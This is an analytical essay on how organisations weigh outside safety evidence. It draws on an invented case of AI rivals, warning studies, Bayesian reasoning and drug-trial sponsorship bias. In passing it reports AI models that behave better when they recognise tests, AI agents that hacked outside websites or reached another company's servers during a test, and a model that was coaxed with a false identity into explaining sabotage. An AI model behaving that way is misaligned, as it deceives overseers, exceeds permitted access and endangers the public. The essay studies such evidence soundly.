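# How organisations come to accept safety evidence from rivals and outsiders

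## What does it mean to accept safety evidence from outside?

Organisations that make or run hazardous technology often learn of a danger from people who do not work for them. A competitor may take a product apart and find a fault, a university laboratory may measure a pollutant, or a foreign government may pass on a warning. Safety evidence is a test result, measurement, incident record or analysis that bears on whether a system can cause serious harm. An outside group is any body that is not part of the organisation receiving the evidence. Scholars of intelligence, conflict prevention, industrial accidents and public health have asked why recipients heed some outside evidence and ignore the rest. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face the same question, because academics, specialist testing bodies and competing developers produce evidence about their systems.

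Accepting an outsider's safety evidence cannot simply mean doing what the outsider wants, because the outsider is sometimes wrong and the organisation often has good reason to distrust them.

### Reaching, crediting and acting

People use "accept" to mean that evidence reaches someone with the authority to act on it, that this person treats it as probably true, or that it changes a decision. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) draw much the same distinctions in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* when they ask why governments notice and accept some warnings of war but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. The abstract of their book, *Warning about War*, gives the sequence as "listened to, believed and acted upon".

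An invented case shows how the steps can happen separately. Alder, a developer, sells a chat model. Birch, a competitor, finds that the model will explain how to disable the alarms at a water-treatment plant if the user poses as a trainee operator. Birch sends Alder the prompts it used and the model's replies.

Suppose the letter goes to a customer-support queue. An engineer there tries the request, sees that Birch is right and adds a filter that blocks that exact wording. The engineer has believed the evidence and acted on it, but nobody who decides on releases hears about it, and the next model goes out with the same weakness.

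Or suppose Alder's head of safety reads the letter the same day and dismisses it as a stunt, thinking Birch probably picked the replies out of hundreds. She still delays the next release by two weeks, because Birch may publish and customers may ask questions. Alder's decision changes even though no one there believes the finding.

Or she has her staff repeat the request, gets the same answers, and releases the model on schedule, reasoning that any operator's manual on the open web contains the same instructions. She believes the evidence but does not act on it, which could be negligence or good judgement, depending on what is in the manuals. Conduct is therefore a poor guide to belief, because an observer would wrongly take the delay for acceptance of the evidence and the on-time release for rejection.

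*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides the performance of a warning into analysis, delivery and the receptivity of decision-makers, and argues that a warning can do well on one and badly on another. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders received warning but hesitated to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

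The American warnings of early 2022 that Russia could invade Ukraine come closest to a controlled comparison. The Biden administration fully accepted them. The French and German governments heard repeated warnings from the same source but remained so unconvinced that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier, and some to the US government's surprise at the fall of Kabul a few months before. Ikani counts the warning in Washington as a success even though the invasion went ahead, because receptivity requires only that leaders weigh a warning on its substance, whether or not they then dismiss it.

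The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Alder can fix the support-queue problem by naming a person to receive such letters, but that wouldn't help if the head of safety thinks Birch is lying. Ikani makes a similar point about official inquiries: if analysts warned their superiors of a threat and the superiors ignored them, calling the whole process a failure leads to reform in the wrong place. The opposite mistake is also common. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) complain that writers on conflict prevention attribute too much to a lack of political will and treat the warning itself as unproblematic, when the source's credibility, the message's content and its delivery all affect the warning's impact.

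### What a safety test of an AI model is

Birch's letter contains a crude safety test. An AI model of this kind takes in text and produces more text, or takes actions on a computer if its developer has connected it to other software. Engineers cannot predict everything it will do from its design, so they find out largely by testing it. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains.

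To examine Birch's worry properly, a tester might write a hundred requests for help with sabotage, some blunt and some disguised. The tester would send each one many times, because the replies vary, and ask specialists to mark which replies would help a saboteur. The resulting rate (say, 12 useful replies in 1,000) may change with the version of the model, whether it has the filters that customers get, and the time and tools available.

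Some tests measure what a model is capable of, in hacking or biology for instance, and a high score may lead the developer to make the public version refuse certain requests. Others look for conduct such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and finding it may lead the developer to disclose the problem or postpone a release. A third group of evaluations examines the company's safety procedures rather than the model. Developers often report results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, though KPBS notes that details of how they got those results can be scant.

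The people who run these tests acknowledge their limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that testing becomes less accurate as systems grow more complex. Time is also short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while a voluntary standard in the field describes twenty or more as often necessary. Some models also now seem to recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

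Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce still ranks these tests among the industry's best evidence on safety, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat at tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But tests can show that a model is unsafe more conclusively than they can show that it is safe. A single useful reply to a saboteur proves that the model can give one, while even a model that has refused a thousand times might comply with a wording nobody tried.

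### Who sends the evidence

A rival is an outside group that competes with the recipient for customers, standing or power. It may understand the technology as well as the recipient does, and it gains if the recipient does badly. A regulator can order a change, so a company may comply with a finding that its own engineers think is mistaken. Those engineers may also suspect officials of being too cautious, since officials get the blame for accidents and little credit for useful products. Academics build their reputations on being right, but also on striking results, and they may never see the inside of a commercial system. Critics and members of the affected public have sometimes seen the harm happen, but recipients find them easy to dismiss because they lack technical training or are campaigning for something.

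Paid evaluators raise the opposite worry, that they will be too lenient. In the NPR report on KPBS's site, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, says that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over those who test their models. The worry can also apply to evaluators that aren't paid in the usual sense. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that such arrangements give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. The concern is greater with embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer.

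A source's type depends on which organisation is receiving its evidence. METR's website lists fifteen reports on models since March 2023, twelve marked as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. All three concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR is therefore an evaluator working by agreement for OpenAI but an uninvited foreign organisation for DeepSeek, which might respond quite differently to the same method and the same staff.

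### What the evidence is about

Suspicion also depends on whose system the claim concerns. When an outsider reports a finding about the recipient's own system, as Birch did, the recipient naturally suspects that the outsider wants to do damage, has misunderstood the product, or has shown only the worst replies. These suspicions are often fair, but they are easy to resolve. Alder has the model, so if Birch hands over its method, Alder can repeat the test in an afternoon without having to judge Birch's character.

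A rival's warning about its own AI system is harder to interpret, because it may also advertise the system. Dangerous abilities in AI are closely related to useful ones, and a model that can break into computer networks can presumably do other skilled work. A car maker that announces a brake fault, by contrast, expects to lose sales, so its warning is more clearly evidence against interest, a finding that its source would have preferred not to report.

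In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Claude Mythos model publicly because the model was too good at finding security flaws. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. HotNews.ro's longer account, *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, reports that he compared the announcement to a threat to drop a bomb, made by someone who sells bomb shelters for $100 million. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate and that very dangerous models would need a different kind of release.

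Within months OpenAI faced the same charge. In July it disclosed that, during an internal security test, its models had gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. John Thickstun of Cornell University called this "primarily a public-relations story", meant to convey that the technology was powerful and worth investing in (Hindustan Times, *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*). By September the leaders of both companies were warning that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Uljan Sharka, the founder of a smaller European AI company, dismissed the safety talk as "a big lie" (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*).

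Critics disagree about the motive for the companies' warnings. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports two views. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, thinks Anthropic wants regulation that would sideline its competitors, while the academic Gary Marcus sees "pre-IPO marketing", an effort to win over the public before the companies sell shares. The warnings could still be true even if the companies benefit from them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes what the companies stand to gain, politically and on the stock market, but also reports that leading developers' AI agents had hacked into outside websites.

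Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the cynical readings altogether. He points out that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. This is a good argument that the speakers mean what they say about AI in general, but it gives much less support to a specific claim about a specific model. Anthropic's leaders could be sincere and still overrate Mythos, and a competitor could not check by running the model unless Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic initially gave access to eleven organisations.

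A rival's assurance that its own system is safe draws the most obvious suspicion, since the rival profits from being believed and usually chose the tests. The deeper problem, which applies even to an honest rival, is that showing something is harmless is far harder than showing it can do harm. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* gives an example from toxicology. When it was written, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for chemicals that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. Models that behave well because they recognise a test weaken assurances most of all. Yet the recipient may want to believe the assurance, because if Birch's model is safe with light safeguards, perhaps Alder can drop some of its expensive ones.

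### Why famous cases mislead

People remember and study the outsiders who proved right and mostly forget the false alarms, so the well-known cases cannot show how often outside warnings deserve belief. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, used public inquiries into three major disasters and found that neglect of outside complaints was one of their common features. This finding helps explain how disasters develop. But governments do not hold inquiries into organisations that ignored complaints and had no disaster, so Turner's cases cannot show how many similar complaints managers were right to ignore.

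The European Environment Agency had the same difficulty with its 2001 volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in which every case was a true warning that went unheeded. The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. To fill the gap, Hansen and Tickner later collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and interviews. They concluded that only four were really false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight.

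The count of four false alarms in 88 cases, which seems to favour the people raising alarms, depends heavily on the definition. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later science showed with high confidence that the risk was absent. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science remained unsettled. The alleged link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism did not count, because no regulator had acted on it. That exclusion makes sense in a study of whether precaution leads to needless regulation, but a manager who wants to know how often outsiders are wrong would surely count the case. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real.

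Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a usable count by taking 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed decades earlier, and judging each in the light of later knowledge. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid. Alarms proved true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or citizens' groups, and the amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist and would have scored poorly if judged by source. The sample includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it would have missed a letter like Birch's, which Alder might read and quietly discard.

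Hindsight distorts the cases further. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Christoph Meyer began the research behind *Warning about War* because he wondered whether past warnings had been as plentiful and as good as people claimed. The book's chapter on the Rwandan genocide of 1994, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), reports that most of the sources cited in the literature contained no warning, and that the picture at the time was more ambiguous than later writers allowed. The genocide is nevertheless the standard example of clear warnings that governments ignored.

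There is also a bias in the other direction, though nobody knows how large it is. Ikani notes that a warning heeded in time can later look like a false alarm because the harm never happens. If Alder fixes its model the week Birch's letter arrives, no plant loses its alarms, and a sceptic can say that none would have lost them anyway.

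## When is it reasonable to discount evidence from an interested source?

An interested source gains or loses depending on what the recipient comes to believe. Birch sells a competing model, so Alder's head of safety had good reason to be suspicious when she dismissed its letter as a stunt. But she could not tell from Birch's motives alone whether Alder's model had the flaw described in the letter. She also needed some idea of how likely Birch would have been to send such a letter if the model were sound.

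### How far suspicion should lower belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before a report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

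Suppose one in ten models like Alder's has a serious flaw, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. An honest tester reports a flaw in 90% of flawed models and, by mistake, in 10% of sound ones. A report of a flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of a flaw.

Now suppose Alder thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch is a partisan who would report a flaw whatever its tests showed. If the model is flawed, the probability that Birch reports a flaw is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If the model is sound, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, so the report raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to only about 16%.

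The report loses value almost entirely because false alarms rise from 10% of sound systems to 55%. Even a one-in-ten chance that Birch is a partisan would lower the 50% to 35%. If Alder were certain that Birch was a partisan, the report would leave the chance of a flaw at its original 10%. Birch's motives can never justify a figure below that, so a manager who becomes more confident in her product after reading a hostile letter has made a mistake. A 16% chance may be enough to act on when a check takes an afternoon and the flaw could disable the alarms at a water plant.

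Only an honest Birch would send a clean report, so the probability of one is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the model is flawed and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it is sound. The 0.5 chance that Birch is honest cancels, leaving a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The chance of a flaw drops to about 1.2%, the same as after a clean report from a tester whom Alder fully trusted. This is why evidence against a source's own interest deserves full weight, and why a biased adviser can still be useful. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) examines the usefulness of biased advisers with a rational-choice model of political advice.

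Alder should also revise its opinion of Birch. After Birch reports a flaw, the chance that Birch is a partisan rises from 50% to about 85%. If Birch retests the model and reports a flaw again, the chance of a flaw rises only from 16% to 17%. Alder would learn more from a matching report by an unconnected tester, even one it suspects just as much, which would raise the chance of a flaw to 25%.

These figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that whether Birch is a partisan is unrelated to whether the model is flawed, which would be false if competitors mostly attacked products they knew to be weak. The second is that a partisan is crude. A cleverer one might send some clean reports to build credibility, or avoid lies that Alder could easily expose. The third is that Birch reports whatever it finds. A real competitor that found nothing would probably keep quiet, so Alder may rarely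 receive the clean reports that deserve the most weight.

Finally, the two companies must not have agreed to praise each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a deal, and that Birch would report honestly without one but give a clean report whatever it finds with one. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 6%. The same worry applies to auditors who review each other's work, and to the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have run on each other's models.

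### Claims that the recipient cannot check

Most interested sources fall between honest testers and crude partisans, in that they know something and would like to shade it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this situation with a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender can say anything without direct penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. In equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

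An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a flaw in Alder's model has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and Birch knows the value. Alder wants its precautions to match the severity, so a flaw of 0.4 would get precautions of 0.4. Birch wants them to be 0.1 higher, because precautions slow Alder down. If Alder took Birch's figures at face value, Birch would add 0.1 to each. Alder would expect this and subtract 0.1, Birch would add more, and Alder would soon learn nothing from the exact figures.

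Birch can still credibly tell Alder whether the flaw is "minor" (below 0.3) or "serious" (above 0.3). Alder responds with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. If the flaw is 0.2, Birch would like precautions of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so Birch gains nothing by exaggerating. The boundary is 0.3 because a flaw of that size would make Birch want precautions of 0.4, halfway between Alder's two responses.

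The sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. If Birch wanted 0.05 more than Alder did, it could credibly use three grades. If it wanted 0.25 more, it could convey nothing, and Alder would do best to ignore its message.

The result requires Alder to know roughly how far Birch's interests differ from its own. Both must also interpret the words in the same way, which nothing guarantees. If Alder ignores every letter, Birch has no reason to write carefully, and this is also an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides expect to do better in the most informative equilibrium. A reader should take the rough sense of a rival's uncheckable claim and disregard its precision. If Birch wrote that 73% of its sabotage requests had succeeded and sent no transcripts, Alder should probably read "73%" as "a lot".

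### Evidence that a source can hide but not fake

A transcript that Alder can reproduce is harder to slant than a percentage. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists who study communication model verifiable information separately. In those models, people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, whereas in the line of models that Crawford and Sobel began, they can say anything.

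The recipient of verifiable information can protect itself by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Suppose a government agency must decide whether Alder may release a model, and knows that Alder has tested it for hacking, biology and deception. Alder submits good results on hacking and biology but nothing on deception. The agency knows that Alder wants approval, so it concludes that the deception results were terrible. Alder would have done better to submit a mediocre result than none, and the same is true of any result better than the worst possible one.

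In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common assumption that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that such competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want. The agency in the example therefore needs information only from Alder.

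An agency that has never heard of deception tests won't notice that one is missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among informants is not generally enough to make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication or information. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competing informants and a sophisticated scepticism.

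The condition that informants have opposed interests is easy to overlook when they are rivals. If Birch wants the agency to block Alder's release, it will supply the deception results that Alder left out. But if Birch's own model has the same weakness, then Birch, like Alder, would prefer that the agency never ask about deception, even though the two companies compete for every customer.

### What sponsors do to drug trials

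Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's, so medicine has unusually good data on how interested testers behave. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviews 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, 33 of them sponsored by a drug company. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favoured the sponsor's drug.

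Companies testing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions. Eli Lilly makes Zyprexa (olanzapine), and Janssen makes Risperdal (risperidone). According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, all five of Lilly's trials found Zyprexa superior, while three of Janssen's four found Risperdal superior.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor, such as the choice of dose. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses add side effects but no benefit. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed 10 or 12. Trials comparing olanzapine with other drugs often capped it at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Some trials admitted patients without stating whether the older drug had already failed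 to help them. Others set out to show that a drug was no worse than its competitor, but required it to achieve only a little over 60% of the competitor's effect. Many reports gave the sponsor's favourable results in detail and put the unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out.

A trial can have any of these features and still be randomised, blinded and competently run. Heres and colleagues thought most of the problems were subtle and did not accuse the sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. They conceded they had no proof that the features had changed any result.

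Head-to-head trials between competitors may be an extreme case. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers on drug and medical-device research in general, found a smaller difference. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

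The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Industry studies did as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

Figures like these could also arise if companies pay to test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pair of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 49% larger when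 its maker was involved.

The effect was larger still where companies opposed each other. It was 83% when Oostrom used only the variation among industry-funded trials, compared with 39% among pairs of drugs with at least one trial free of industry funding. Oostrom explains that two competing companies push results in opposite directions, while a government agency or university has no particular reason to favour either drug. This helps account for the gap between the 90% in Heres and colleagues' sample and the modest ratios in the Cochrane review.

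Oostrom disagrees with Heres and colleagues about where the bias comes from. Oostrom found that dosage, trial length, enrolment and patient characteristics were similar whoever funded the trial, and that adjusting for them hardly changed the result. Most of the effect arose because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and adding unpublished trials to the data made the effect shrink. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, which compared the published literature with US Food and Drug Administration files, lists five trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, two of which never appeared in a journal.

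Oostrom's evidence is stronger on this point because it compares like with like, while Heres and colleagues only identified features that might matter. But about three-quarters of Oostrom's data concern antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sponsors could also have chosen design features that are not recorded in the data. The doses that worried Heres and colleagues may therefore have mattered in the trials they read, even if doses explain little across psychiatric drugs.

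### Did doctors discount company trials too much?

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested how doctors respond to a sponsor's name. They sent abstracts to 503 internists in the United States, and 269 took part. Each abstract described a trial of one of three invented drugs, and the researchers randomly varied the trial's quality and funding source. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a trial's quality depended on randomisation, blinding, the number of patients, how many dropped out, the length of follow-up and the choice of outcome.

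The doctors had more confidence in the better trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs they tested, according to NEJM Clinician. But industry funding made them rate a trial as less rigorous, trust it less and be less inclined to prescribe the drug. They most trusted trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down good and bad industry trials by similar amounts.

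The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes researchers who worried about readers discounting trials because of who funded them. In their view, a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". They argue that two trials with the same design provide the same evidence, so a reader who trusts one less because of its funding is judging the sponsor when they could judge the data.

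It is reasonable to discount a company's trial, even one with flawless methods, when readers can't tell how many other trials the company ran. Suppose a company runs three equally rigorous trials of a drug and publishes one that favours it, if there is one. Each trial has a 90% chance of favouring the drug if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A favourable result from a single trial that the company was bound to publish would have a likelihood ratio of 9. With three trials, the chance that at least one favours the drug is 99.9% if it works and 27.1% if it doesn't, so the published result has a likelihood ratio of only about 3.7 and deserves less weight.

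The doctors were therefore right to apply some discount even when the methods looked equally good. Cochrane found that the standard checks do not detect the bias, and Oostrom concludes that readers should discount a sponsor's results substantially. But similar discounts for good and bad trials are hard to defend. Large trials are expensive (Oostrom puts the average late-stage trial at $35 million), so a company can't easily run several and leave the failures unpublished. Registration should also reduce the discount. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials publicly in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect both after that date and among registered trials, although other norms about openness were changing at the same time.

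It is also uncertain how much doctors discount industry-funded evidence in practice. Kesselheim and colleagues' participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, which may have prompted them to show scepticism. A later randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), found that disclosing industry funding did not affect how credible they found a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome, whoever had paid for it. A three-arm trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

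The Dutch psychiatrists' own ties seemed to matter more. Those who saw pharmaceutical representatives or had received company funding found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. These are only associations, since the psychiatrists' contacts were not randomly assigned. Still, recipients have interests too, and an organisation may discount an outsider's finding because it threatens the organisation's status rather than because the source is unreliable.

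### What rerunning a test settles

Unlike a doctor, who can't repeat a clinical trial before writing a prescription, Alder can repeat Birch's test, because Birch tested Alder's own model. Birch's motives therefore matter much less. Suppose Alder's staff test as accurately as the honest tester in the earlier example, and that their mistakes are independent of one another. After the letter, the chance of a flaw was 50% if Alder fully trusted Birch and 10% if Alder was certain that Birch was a partisan. One confirming test by Alder's own staff raises these figures to 90% and 50%. After three confirming tests they are 99.9% and 98.8%, so two managers who disagreed completely about Birch would nearly agree about the flaw.

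One rerun may be enough to check a finding like Birch's, because an engineer only has to read the reply. Birch's motives then affect little more than how soon Alder does the check.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that a rerun is independent, because it repeats the original test's choices. If a competitor's trial gives patients 12 mg of risperidone, an exact repetition will probably find the same side effects and be just as unfair to the drug. Heres and colleagues wrote that only a "remake" of a trial without the suspected bias could show whether the bias had mattered. They also suggested that companies ask a competitor to recommend the dose of its own drug before the trial begins. Birch could similarly ask Alder which version of the model to test and which filters customers get. If Alder answered, it would be harder for Alder to complain about the set-up afterwards.

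Rerunning the reported tests also doesn't correct for selective reporting. If Birch tried 500 requests and sent the three that worked, all three may work again at Alder. Alder then knows that the weakness is real, but not whether an ordinary saboteur would be likely to find it. To learn that, Alder needs the other 497 requests, or new ones that its own staff write before they see any results.

Asking Birch whether it left anything out may not be enough. The James Lind Library's history of sponsorship bias describes how Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols, submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s, with the reports that followed. Whether an outcome was reported depended partly on whether the result was statistically significant. The investigators denied suppressing any data, but the protocols clearly showed that they had. Chan and colleagues could establish this only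 because the committee had kept the original plans. Alder would therefore learn more from a dated list of the tests Birch intended to run than from Birch's assurance that it had sent everything.

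## Why do organisations pass over good evidence from outside?

Suppose Alder's engineers rerun Birch's requests and get the same replies. Birch's motives then hardly matter, but Alder may still do nothing. Its staff may undervalue the finding because it came from another group, or fear that using it will lower their own standing. Or they may believe the finding and intend to use it, but have no process for changing the product in response.

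These explanations make different predictions. If loyalty to the group is the cause, Alder's staff should think better of the same letter with a colleague's name on it. If status is the cause, their opinion should depend on that colleague's status. If routine is the cause, the name should make little difference, and even a finding that Alder had commissioned and trusted could go unused.

### Not-invented-here syndrome

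Not-invented-here syndrome is a group's tendency to undervalue knowledge because it came from outside. The idea began as folklore among engineers. As Katz and Allen (1980) describe it in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, a team whose membership stays the same for years starts to think it "possesses a monopoly on knowledge" in its field. They tested the idea at the research laboratory of a large American corporation, where 345 professionals worked in 50 project groups.

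On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew. Groups whose members averaged less than 18 months on the project scored 4.29. Those averaging between 18 months and five years scored 4.8 to 4.9, and those averaging five years or more scored 4.07. Members' ages did not explain the decline. Three earlier studies had found a similar rise and fall, although the peak came anywhere from 16 months to about five years.

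Katz and Allen fitted a curve to their results:

performance = 4.89 × tenure^0.27 × e^(−0.10 × tenure)

Tenure here is the members' average number of years on the project. The middle term rises quickly and then flattens, which Katz and Allen attribute to colleagues learning to work together. The last term shrinks steadily, and they suggest that the syndrome may be the reason. Performance peaks at 0.27 ÷ 0.10 = 2.7 years. The curve accounts for over 80% of the variation, but only after they smoothed the data with a moving average, which removes much of the scatter between groups.

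The records of who talked to whom only partly fit the folklore. Among the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least two and a half years, longer-serving groups talked less with professionals outside the company. But they also talked less among themselves, whereas a team uniting against outsiders should have talked more. Contact with suppliers and customers did not vary with tenure.

It is also doubtful that losing touch with outsiders was what hurt these groups. In the 12 groups that did development work, the correlation between tenure and performance was −0.39. It barely changed, to −0.42, when Katz and Allen controlled for contact with outside professionals, but shrank to −0.20 when they controlled for contact with other divisions of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing. In the 12 technical service groups, conversation within the team explained more of the decline than conversation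 with outside professionals did. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that long-standing teams did worse mainly because they talked less to colleagues inside the company.

The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline to less communication within the group and with critical outside sources. Neither version measured whether anyone had rejected an outside idea. A team that never meets outsiders won't hear their ideas, which is different from hearing them and refusing to believe them. Cause and effect could also run the other way if managers moved the best people off failing projects and left the rest where they were.

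Later researchers attributed the syndrome to people's attitudes rather than their contacts. Hannen, Antons and Piller (2019), in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation*, call it a persistent decision-making error that arises from a bias against external knowledge. This definition is closer to the phrase's usual meaning, but few studies have measured what causes such a bias or how much harm it does. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Beating ‘Not Invented Here’ Syndrome* reports that projects were less likely to succeed where the bias was stronger. This is a correlation, and trouble on a project may well make people more defensive.

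The same article describes "doubters", who are chronically sceptical of outside knowledge, and suggests that companies judge their work partly on how open they are to it. Huawei, for instance, ties its engineers' appraisals to the results of collaborations with outsiders. An incentive like that might help a company take up useful inventions, but it is risky for safety evidence, because an engineer with a target for accepting outside findings has a reason to accept bad ones.

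### Changing the name on a proposal

Experiments can isolate the effect of a source's identity by changing only the name attached to the same content. In an early example, Constance Stillinger and her co-authors asked American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to cut their nuclear arms drastically. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

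Reactive devaluation is psychologists' term for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as a barrier to settling disputes. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern with real documents. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

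Some of this discounting is sensible. The pedestrians could not work out for themselves how the arms cuts would affect the balance of power, and Gorbachev's support was a reason to think the plan served Soviet interests. In bargaining, what helps one side often hurts the other. These experiments do not show how much of the discount was justified.

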